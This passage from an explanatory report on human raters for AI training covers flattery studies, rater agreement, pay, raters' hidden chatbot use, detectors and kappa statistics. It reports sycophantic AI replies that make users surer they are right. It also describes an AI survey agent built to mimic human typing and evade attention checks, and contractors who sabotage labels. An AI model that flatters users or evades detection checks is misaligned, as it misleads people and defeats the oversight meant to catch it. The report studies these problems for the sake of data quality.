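| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

Participants called the AI objective or fair about equally often whether it supported or opposed them, which suggests they didn't recognise the support as flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, adds an experiment in which 801 people read replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Supportive replies made people surer that they were right, whichever label they saw.

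These experiments compared an AI that took the user's side with one that took the other side. They don't show how people would rate a balanced reply, and some of the 9% difference may come from disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. The participants were also judging advice about their own behaviour, real or imagined, and a contractor who reads a stranger's conversation has less reason to be offended. But in PRISM, and in much of Community Alignment, people rated answers to their own prompts. They knew best what they wanted from the reply, but were also the most likely to be flattered by it. A developer who lets users rate their own conversations should also have someone with no stake in the conversation check whether each reply's conclusions follow from the facts.

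### How far experts and crowds agree

An expert adds little when crowd workers have everything they need to judge an item. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers decided whether 1,200 TikTok items were hostile to immigrants. An expert who hadn't seen their answers then labelled 120 of the items and agreed with the majority on 88.3%. The expert agreed on 96.3% of the items where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% of those where it was split. This suggests sending only the split items to an expert, but whether that works depends on the subject. Most people can recognise hostility to immigrants, but ten parents could easily agree on a wrong answer about aspirin.

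*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 165 crowd workers in the United States with the people who had originally coded the same texts for research. The crowd workers agreed with those coders less than the coders agreed with one another, even on the tasks where the coders were most consistent. Some of this disagreement probably came from ambiguous texts rather than carelessness, because the crowd workers disagreed more about texts that had also divided the coders.

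Experts also disagree, especially about qualities that require interpretation. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts independently labelled how AI models responded when users disputed a claim. Across 100 replies, they agreed 77.5% of the time, a chance-corrected score of 0.58. Their score was 0.91 for whether the model had explicitly apologised, which takes little interpretation to judge.

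High agreement can also be misleading. Cheng and Lee's team had two trained research assistants check 388 sentences describing actions that an AI might do harm by endorsing. The assistants agreed on 85% of the sentences, which the researchers considered in line with other reliable judgments of this kind. But one assistant marked 85% of the sentences as harmful and the other marked 97%. Two people labeling at random at those rates would agree about 83% of the time. The assistants may well have been right that most of the sentences were harmful, but their agreement is weak evidence that they could tell which ones weren't.

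A developer should have at least two experts label a sample of the same items before treating either one's labels as correct. If the experts often disagree, the labels may be poorly defined, and hiring a more eminent expert won't fix that.

### Pay, time limits, instructions and training

Even a capable rater can produce poor labels when rushed or confused. Most of the evidence on this comes from workers' own accounts, which are good evidence of how they worked but can't establish how accurate their labels were.

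Hosking and colleagues measured one effect of instructions. Some of their crowd workers looked for specific errors before giving an overall score, while others gave only the score. The first group's scores followed the errors more closely for almost every error type, so a checklist can change what people mean by "good". The size of the effect is uncertain, because these workers had marked the errors themselves and may have wanted their scores to match.

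The crowd workers may have missed so many false statements because they spent little time on each pair of replies. They earned £0.60 per pair, a median of more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than 2 minutes 50 seconds on each one. In that time they had to read the prompt and both replies, look for at least seven kinds of error, and check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A fixed payment per pair rewards people who skip the checking. The researchers didn't vary the pay or the time, so their experiment doesn't measure how many more errors slower workers would have caught.

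Workers describe stronger pressures. The Communications Workers of America, a union, and the group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they were regularly assigned tasks without adequate training. The union campaigns for better conditions, and the 160 respondents may not be typical of the industry. A contractor told bianet that one client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. If that is accurate, a rater on the project who stopped to check a doubtful claim could have lost the fee for the whole task.

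Pay can also influence which examples enter a dataset. circe's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a friend who wrote maths problems for AI training. He earned $50 an hour for writing problems and $25 for reviewing other people's, but nothing if the model solved his problem too quickly. This is a second-hand account of one person's experience, but the scheme it describes would reward workers for finding problems that are hard for the model, whether or not those problems are useful.

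Community Alignment offered better conditions. Zhang and colleagues paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They trained every rater, included attention tests, and had people audit the raters' written explanations. These precautions are sensible, but because every rater was trained, we can't tell from the dataset how much difference the training made. A developer could find out by randomly giving half the raters more time or training, then comparing the two halves on items with known answers.

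### Choosing raters for three tasks

Suppose a developer has two replies to a bereaved user and wants to know which one people would find more comforting. It should ask a broad range of the product's users, in their own languages. It should record their religion as well as their age and gender, and include both religious and secular replies. A bereavement counsellor could warn that a reply might do harm, but can't report what users prefer.

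For a second task, the developer has 1,200 replies and wants to know which break a written safety policy. Trained contractors suit this work because they can judge each reply by reading it against the policy. They should practise on examples with explained answers, have someone to ask about unclear cases, and be paid hourly. Several contractors can label each reply, and an expert on the policy can decide the cases where they disagree. At the rates in the TikTok study, about 390 of the 1,200 replies would go to the expert, who would overrule the majority on about 110. The contractors would agree on the other 810, but the expert would disagree with about 30 of those labels, so it's worth having the expert check a random sample of them too. A policy on chemical weapons or medicines would need specialist raters from the start.

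Finally, the developer wants to know whether the advice about the feverish child is medically correct. This calls for at least two doctors who treat children, working separately and with time to look things up, and a third doctor to settle disagreements. Parents can still judge whether the advice is clear, but their votes shouldn't be used to measure its accuracy. The developer can test the doctors beforehand on pairs of replies with known answers, making the worse reply longer and more confident in half of them. A doctor who gets 19 out of 20 right when the better reply also sounds better, but only 11 out of 20 when it sounds worse, is swayed by style.

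## Keeping human labels human

A developer who hires two doctors to check the advice about the feverish child is paying for two independent medical judgments. Suppose one of the doctors pastes both replies into a chatbot and submits its verdict. The label may be correct, and the explanation may be better written than the doctor's own would have been. But the developer now has one doctor's judgment and one chatbot's, so a match wouldn't show that two doctors agree. A project that provides AI help openly can record who used it and take that into account, which it can't do when the help is undisclosed.

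### What the label loses

Many labels are valuable because the rater has experience that a chatbot lacks. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that an AI can answer a survey about shampoo fluently and at length though it has never used any. A chatbot can likewise pick the reply that would comfort a bereaved person, but it does so by predicting how bereaved people would react, without having been bereaved itself.

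Undisclosed AI use can also count one chatbot's answer several times. Suppose ten raters compare two replies. Six judge for themselves and favour reply B by four to two, while the other four ask the same chatbot, which picks A. Reply A wins by six to four, although most of the raters who judged for themselves preferred B. The labels are even more misleading if the developer uses them to check a model judge. If the judge agrees with people 70% of the time, but 30% of the raters copied their answers from it, the measured agreement will be 79%.

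A summarising task provides evidence that AI makes answers more alike. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) paid people on Prolific to summarise medical abstracts, and trained a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to pick out summaries that AI had probably written. These were better by one measure, keeping 40.1% of the abstracts' essential keywords, against 31.2% for the human summaries. They were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% against 27.1% on a measure of similarity.

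A quality check may favour raters who use AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific. Those who appeared to have used AI or other outside help outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations, a very large gap. But they answered questionnaires less consistently, as inattentive people might.

### Estimates from writing tasks

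Researchers have mostly measured AI use on writing tasks, where pasted text leaves evidence. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) studied workers summarising medical abstracts on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers trained a classifier on older human summaries and new ones from ChatGPT, then ran it on 46 summaries by 44 workers. It labelled 46% of them as synthetic, or 33% when the researchers counted only near-certain classifications. As a check, they used keystroke records to identify five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human.

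The Prolific study followed a month later and found a similar rate. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since chatbots and people's habits have changed. The researchers also chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for AI, which makes a high rate more likely.

More recently, Xu and Malkin (2026) compared the two platforms in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, which surveyed 250 people in all about drones and privacy. A script recorded copying and pasting. The researchers flagged anyone who copied the survey's text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. The table gives their results for the basic five-minute survey alongside the earlier estimates.

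| Study | Date and platform | People | Main evidence | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, first study | June 2023, MTurk | 44 | Text classifier | 33% to 46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, follow-up | July 2023, Prolific | 161 | Text classifier | 33% to 35% of summaries |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | May to July 2025, Prolific | 928 | Keystrokes | About 9% of people |
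| Xu and Malkin | July to August 2025, Prolific | 50 | Pasting and admissions | 8% of people |
| Xu and Malkin | July to August 2025, MTurk | 49 | Pasting and admissions | 83.7% of people |

The lower figures for Prolific in 2025 don't show that AI use fell, because the tasks and detection methods had changed. Xu and Malkin's 8% is only four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance, but 40.8% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Nobody knows which answers came from AI, because the pasting rules would have missed anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer and could have flagged people who used a chatbot only to correct their grammar.

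*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had observed AI use. A researcher who had noticed one case would count the same as one who had noticed hundreds, so this figure doesn't measure the share of workers who used AI or of answers written with it. People worried about the problem were probably more likely to take part, which would raise the figure, but some of the other 56 may have missed AI use. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

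### Why these rates don't apply to preference labels

None of these studies measured how often raters use AI to choose between two replies. The rate could be lower than for writing, because clicking on a reply is quicker than pasting both into a chatbot. It could also be higher, because comparing two long replies honestly means reading both and checking their facts, while a chatbot can answer with one letter. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* predicts that workers will use AI on multiple-choice tasks, if they don't already, but doesn't test this.

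Xu and Malkin found a hint that carelessness may be a bigger problem than AI use when people click answers rather than write them. Their survey included a multiple-choice question about a paragraph participants had just been shown. All three chatbots tested answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. The researchers think some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. However, 41 of the 46 suspected AI users were on MTurk, so the difference may have more to do with that platform than with AI.

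A click is also harder to investigate, because it leaves no text to classify and involves no pasting. Xu and Malkin tried counting how often people left the survey's browser tab. A rule based on frequent switching matched their other evidence for 79.9% of participants, only slightly more than the 77% that a rule flagging nobody would have matched.

### Contractors who use AI or choose the worse reply

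Contractors who train commercial AI systems have described the same problem. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and spoke to three people who worked on OpenAI projects. Two of them said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that this happened "all the time", and one admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter. The staffing firm Mercor told Cox that it forbids contractors to use AI on projects and removes anyone it catches. This is good evidence that some contractors use AI and that companies punish them for it. Some projects had more than ten thousand contractors, according to one document, but nobody counted the cases, so we don't know how common the practice is.

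A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they either chose replies at random or deliberately chose the worst one, to sabotage the training. Again, one anonymous account can't establish a rate, but we can estimate how much damage such people could do. Suppose careful raters choose the better reply 80% of the time. If 5% of the raters click at random, overall accuracy falls to 78.5%. If that 5% can judge as well as the others but deliberately choose the reply they think is worse, accuracy falls to 77%, so a saboteur does twice as much damage as someone who pays no attention. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. Those others may outvote a saboteur, but only if several people label each pair.

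Some careless labels come from people who can't do the work, so blocking AI wouldn't improve those labels. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes survey-takers who looked like bots but turned out to be people abroad who knew little English and wanted the fee.

### The dispute over AI agents

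An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by itself, could replace the human rater entirely. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one to take surveys. He gave it a memory of its earlier answers and a persona with traits such as age, education and income. It imitated human mouse movements and typed one key at a time, with plausible typos and corrections. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

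Westwood's experiment shows that such an agent can complete a survey. He believes AI fraud is already happening but acknowledges that no one has measured its extent precisely. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accuse him of conflating people who get help from AI with agents that act alone. They also argue that passing one survey's checks is much easier than lasting on a platform such as Prolific, where an agent would need a credible account history and would have to avoid tools that look for coordinated activity. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026.

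*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a larger study of 5,200 respondents recruited through ten platforms, supports their side. Its detector flagged 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned bots than of language models. The quality of human answers also varied by type of platform, and this variation had an effect several times larger than that of agents or AI-assisted answers.

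Prolific has a commercial interest in this result because it sells access to human participants. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the company funded the study, created the detector and employs two of the authors. One of them, Andrew Gordon, also signed the reply to Westwood and helped write the 2023 study of AI use on Prolific. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific hasn't shared the detector with them. Rothschild and colleagues make a similar complaint about Westwood, who withheld his agent's code.

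In Prolific's own test, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The AI surveys came from four commercial products and an agent that Prolific had built, so the test doesn't show that the detector would catch Westwood's agent. If the detector misses agents designed to avoid detection, the 1% figure is too low.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues have since developed tests that could separate verified humans from three AI agents (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 2026). They used the tests on seven platforms and found that the rate of AI responses varied widely. Tchernichovski and Jacoby, commenting on this work in PNAS, conclude that agents are already corrupting survey data. A developer shouldn't assume that the rate on one platform applies to another, or that any survey result applies to contractors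 who compare chatbot replies.

### What each safeguard catches

The easiest safeguard is to ask people not to use AI. In the Prolific follow-up, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 people to different combinations of requests not to use AI and obstacles to using it. The table shows the classifier's estimates of AI use.

| | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
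| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request not to use AI with an obstacle to using it reduced AI use more than either did alone, but more than half of the AI use remained. A vaguer request for people to use their own words had little effect. People who received the direct request also kept fewer of the essential keywords in their summaries. Asking people afterwards isn't enough to identify AI users, since only 11 of the 31 people whose work showed strong signs of AI use admitted it.

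Instructions may deter some AI agents as well. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial browser agents to complete their surveys. When the survey asked participants not to use AI, Claude's agent refused in all 30 attempts and Gemini's also completed none. Perplexity's completed seven of 30, each time selecting the answer that it couldn't guarantee not to use AI. These were ordinary products given simple prompts. Westwood's agent shows that someone determined to cheat can build one that behaves differently.

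Blocking copy and paste can make the data worse. Xu and Malkin tried it with 51 people on MTurk and still suspected at least 27.5% of using AI. That is far below the 83.7% they found on MTurk without the block, though they had to use different evidence because there were no pastes to record. But 29.4% of people now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Keystroke data was also missing from 13.7% of responses, probably because people had disabled or altered the script. The block seems to have reduced AI use without getting people to do the work themselves. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting and recording it instead, which preserves the evidence of AI use.

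Keystroke records are useful for written explanations, as long as raters know the developer is collecting them. They are less useful for preference labels, although a developer can record how long the rater stayed on the page and whether they copied the replies. A rater who photographs the screen with a phone would leave no trace of copying.

Speed is a poor guide to AI use. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had observed AI use, 28 took unusually fast work as a sign of it. In the Prolific follow-up, people who admitted using AI finished about 22% faster. But the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took longer, a median of about 10 minutes against 6, though that difference could be due to chance. Still, a rater who finishes a long comparison in five seconds almost certainly hasn't read it, whether or not they used AI.

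Attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, catch people who aren't reading, but a chatbot can follow the instruction too. Known-answer items are more informative. Suppose a developer hides 20 pairs among the ordinary ones, each with an agreed better reply, and stops using any rater who gets fewer than 15 right. A careful rater who is right 90% of the time has about a 99% chance of passing, while someone clicking at random has about a 2% chance. A saboteur who always chooses the worse reply will get almost none right. But the hidden pairs mustn't be too obvious, or the saboteur will recognise them and answer them honestly.

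A rater who copies a good chatbot's answers will pass this test easily. The developer could add pairs that careful people get right and popular chatbots get wrong, but would have to retest them whenever the chatbots changed. If a rater made a few of the same mistakes as a chatbot, that would be a reason to look more closely but wouldn't prove cheating.

### When a detector accuses the wrong people

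Even a fairly accurate detector can wrongly flag many honest raters when few people use AI. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI users (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of everyone else (its specificity). The table shows what would happen with 1,000 raters. The second and third rows roughly match the rates that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific and MTurk.

| Raters who use AI | AI users flagged | Honest raters flagged | Share of accusations that are wrong |
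|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 80 | 72 | 46 | 39% |
| 840 | 756 | 8 | 1% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but the first row has far more honest raters who could be wrongly flagged than the last. "95% specific" therefore doesn't mean that a flag has a 95% chance of being right. Small tests also leave a detector's false-positive rate uncertain. Prolific's detector flagged none of 124 people, but a detector that wrongly flags 2% of people would still flag no one in a test of that size about 8% of the time.

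One research team made this kind of mistake with real data when it suggested, from patterns in response times, that bots might have entered one of its Prolific datasets (*Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*). The team later accepted another researcher's demonstration that the patterns weren't sufficient evidence.

The OpenAI project document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers to use AI detection tools, because they are unreliable, and instructs them to judge the overall pattern instead. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work, all of which an honest rater might produce. The document also forbids them to explain their suspicions to the rater, since this would make AI use easier to hide. That may be true, but it means a wrongly accused rater cannot answer the charge.

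A second check would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If the two were independent and equally accurate, requiring both to flag a rater would catch about 65 of the 80 AI users in the middle row and wrongly flag only two honest people. Two checks based on writing style would do much worse, because they would tend to flag the same honest people. A style check would work better combined with keystroke records, or with a short call in which the rater explains a few recent labels.

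The developer can also decide what to do with the labels before deciding whether anyone cheated. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend comparing the results with and without the suspect answers. If the new model wins 58% of comparisons with the flagged raters included and 57% without them, it barely matters to the result whether the accusations are right. If its win rate falls to 49%, the developer should have new raters label the flagged raters' pairs again. In either case, the developer should be slow to withhold pay, because 46 of the 118 flagged raters in the middle row did the work themselves. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the people they suspected.

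## Measuring disagreement and finding its cause

Even careful, honest raters give conflicting labels. A developer needs to measure how often labels conflict and then find out why, because each cause has its own remedy. Retraining helps a careless rater, and rewording the question helps raters who misread it, but neither will settle a real difference of opinion.

### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can be misleadingly high when one label is rare.

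| | Second rater says harmful | Second rater says safe |
|---|---|---|
| First rater says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| First rater says safe | 5 | 85 |

Two raters agree on 90 out of 100 replies. But the first rater called ten replies harmful, and the second called five of those ten safe.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck. If both raters labelled at random but still called 10% of replies harmful, they would both say "harmful" 1% of the time and both say "safe" 81% of the time, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa takes the agreement above that level and divides it by the most that was possible:

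$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two research assistants whose 85% agreement was barely above chance would have a kappa of about 0.12.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the raters had both called 45 replies harmful and 45 safe, and split on the other ten as before, they would still agree on 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Readers can't fairly compare kappas from datasets with very different shares of harmful replies, so a developer should publish the whole table.

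Krippendorff's alpha equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. In the example these are 10% and 18.1%, so alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of raters, even if some skipped items. It can also treat scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5, as weighted kappa does for two raters.

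The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, so their agreement beyond chance was about the same as that of the two raters who agreed on 90% of the harm labels. For the helpful and harmless dataset it released in 2022, Anthropic reported that its researchers and crowd workers agreed only about 63% of the time, a kappa of roughly 0.26. This doesn't establish that Anthropic's labels were worse, because the 63% compares two different groups of people, and agreement also falls when the replies are nearly equal in quality.

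### Two explanations for 73% agreement

Suppose one reply in every pair is truly better, and each rater independently picks the wrong one with probability $e$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.73$$

If two labelers choosing between two replies agree about 73% of the time, and each independently makes mistakes at the same rate, that rate could be about 16%. Agreement would also be about 73% if nobody made mistakes but 84% of people preferred one reply and 16% preferred the other, because two people picked at random would agree with probability $0.84^2 + 0.16^2$.

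Hiring more raters won't reveal which explanation is right, because if 100 people label the pair, about 84 will choose the same reply under either one. But the developer should respond differently to each. If the other 16 made mistakes, the majority is right and the developer can train on its choice. If they have different tastes, a system trained on the majority's choice will give them the reply they like less every time.

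Asking the same 100 people again a week later shows whether the 16 dissenters made random mistakes or have a settled preference. If they made random mistakes, about 13 of them will join the majority the second time, and about 13 people from the majority will make a mistake. If they have a settled preference, all 16 will give the same label again. However, a label that people repeat can still be wrong, as with the parents who didn't know about aspirin.

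An average of 73% could also come from a mix of two kinds of pair. If raters were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would agree 73% of the time overall. Extra raters would then help tell the two kinds apart, because their votes would be nearly unanimous on some pairs and close to even on others.

### Separating the causes

Disagreement has at least five causes, and a developer can test for each by changing one thing and asking again. The examples below are invented.

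| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A doctor clicks on the wrong reply | Ask the same doctor again later. The odd label disappears |
| Ambiguous item | The parent never gives the child's temperature, so one doctor imagines a mild fever and another a dangerous one | Add the missing fact. The doctors now agree |
| Unclear instruction | Raters understand "helpful" differently | Split or reword the question. Raters now agree on many items |
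| Different values | Some parents want a blunt warning and others want a gentle one | Repeat the item, reword it and clarify the instruction. Each parent keeps the same view |
| No settled opinion | A rater has no view on which of two polite greetings is better, but must choose | Repeat or reword the item. The answer changes, even when the rater takes time |

A rater may label the same item differently on a second viewing because of a slip or because they have no settled opinion. Slips occur on easy items as well as hard ones, and a rater who is shown a mistaken label again will usually withdraw it, while a rater with no settled opinion may defend either answer. Offering a "cannot judge" option also helps to tell the two causes apart.

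If people disagree because of their values, their answers should follow a pattern across related items. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in judgments of harm by asking 100 people from Prolific to rate the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. A question about Seattle's weather marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. Ratings varied most for prompts in the middle and upper range, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents.

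The participants also described their backgrounds and completed questionnaires on values, morality and empathy. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm scores, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But these traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Much of the variation was between prompts, which raters' traits could not explain, so traits account for a larger share of the disagreement about any one prompt. Even so, knowing a person's background helps little in predicting how harmful they will find a request. The remaining disagreement may come partly from values that the questionnaires missed and partly from causes other than values.

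A forced choice can create disagreement between people who would have accepted either reply. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, so both dates are defensible. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged replies to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of its three replies as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were acceptable to a majority.

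The researchers argue that the accepted replies reflect different but valid outlooks. The 79% figure is weak evidence for that, because participants accepted 65% of all the replies they saw. Random acceptance at that rate would still have given about 80% of prompts two replies with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, and some give coherent local or practical grounds for a reply that didn't win. As a simple check based on the study, a developer can ask raters who split on a pair whether they would object to the reply they rejected.

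### What raters disagree about

Many disagreements about chatbot replies concern style. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual labels from two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both replies in a pair on a scale from 1 to 5, for about 12,000 pairs. The paper called a pair "diverging" if raters preferred different replies, unless all the labels were ties or slight preferences. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Agreement was low, with weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters had strong preferences in opposite directions.

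The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. The table shows the most common ones. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
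| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In some comparisons, a rater could reasonably prefer either reply. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one reply was 356 words long while the other was 53. Another user told the model to pretend to be a database server. In one reply the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

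Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because they inferred the causes from the text and didn't ask the original raters to explain their choices or label the pairs again. If raters split over a long and a short reply, they could have firm preferences about length, or they could have cared little and picked on a whim. The researchers also found the causes hard to classify. When three of them independently coded 50 more pairs from each dataset, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 and 0.58.

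Their findings are a good reason not to dismiss every minority label as a mistake, as developers do when they keep only the majority's choice. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement entirely, so no one could use it to study those splits, and the researchers had to get the individual labels from the dataset's creators.

### When a rater has no settled opinion

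People can answer a question without having an opinion about it. Ghafouri and colleagues cite 1964 research on political attitudes, in which Philip Converse found that people who answered the same question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Social scientists call such answers non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic later described constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. That is why the same treatment can sound better when described by its 90% survival rate than by its 10% death rate.

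A constructed preference may still be useful for training. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks reply A in 75% of settings has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. But with a non-attitude, there is no preference to learn. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both constructed preferences and non-attitudes in the PRISM and PluriHarms ratings.

Some PRISM participants scored identical replies more than once. The researchers started with nearly identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They narrowed these to 44 cases with exactly the same prompt, reply and model, where the scores differed by 35 points on average. They then judged the likely cause of each difference.

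| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

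The 57% is a share of large inconsistencies, not of all ratings, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. They classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and other generic remarks as non-attitudes. They see this as support for their categories, but they had used the type of content to assign cases to those categories.

Participants may not have given these scores on separate occasions, as the researchers say they did. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, people scored two replies from the same model in each turn, so some identical replies may have appeared together. Four of the nine examples the researchers print include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the slider, so some participants may have scored one copy without moving the slider for the other.

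Kirk and colleagues found much smaller differences in PRISM. They identified 44 other cases (the matching number is a coincidence) in which the same person scored identical replies, usually from two related models answering the same prompt. The median difference was 1 point and the average was 5.8, compared with 35.4 when different people scored the same reply. These participants generally saw the identical replies at the same time and could make the scores match, so this isn't a test of stability either. Neither analysis measures how often people would change their scores after a week.

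Ghafouri and colleagues give conflicting figures for the rate of inconsistency in PRISM. In their main count, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%) are inconsistent. In an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) are. The larger set probably includes different replies to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

#### Reworded prompts

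PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers looked for pairs of prompts with similar meanings. They found seven and considered three of them equivalent. On those three, 47 of 281 pairs of scores (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown.

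| Pair treated as equivalent | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' education at Goldman Sachs | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The app prompts are the best evidence of instability. Their average scores were nearly equal, yet more than a fifth of participants gave them very different scores. The reactor prompts are less convincing because participants rated the first 15 points higher on average. They may have seen a real difference between ignoring alarms to increase reactivity and trying to raise power output. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and reasonable people could disagree with those choices.

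Even the app prompts can't show that the wording caused the changes, since the same people might have scored an identical prompt differently the second time. A developer can separate these effects by repeating some items word for word and rewording others. If 10% of labels change on exact repeats and 25% change on reworded items, the new wording probably accounts for most of the 15-point difference.

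#### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues gave every PluriHarms participant an inconsistency score. The score was how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as child harm or privacy, divided by how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. Most people's ratings varied less within themes than in the random sets, which is evidence that their answers had some structure. The more consistent half of participants rated prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

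The researchers conclude that unreliable raters make harm judgments too lenient. But their measure can make raters look unreliable for noticing differences between prompts. Li and colleagues had deliberately created prompts at many levels of harm, so a careful rater should give different scores to a mild and a severe request on the same theme.

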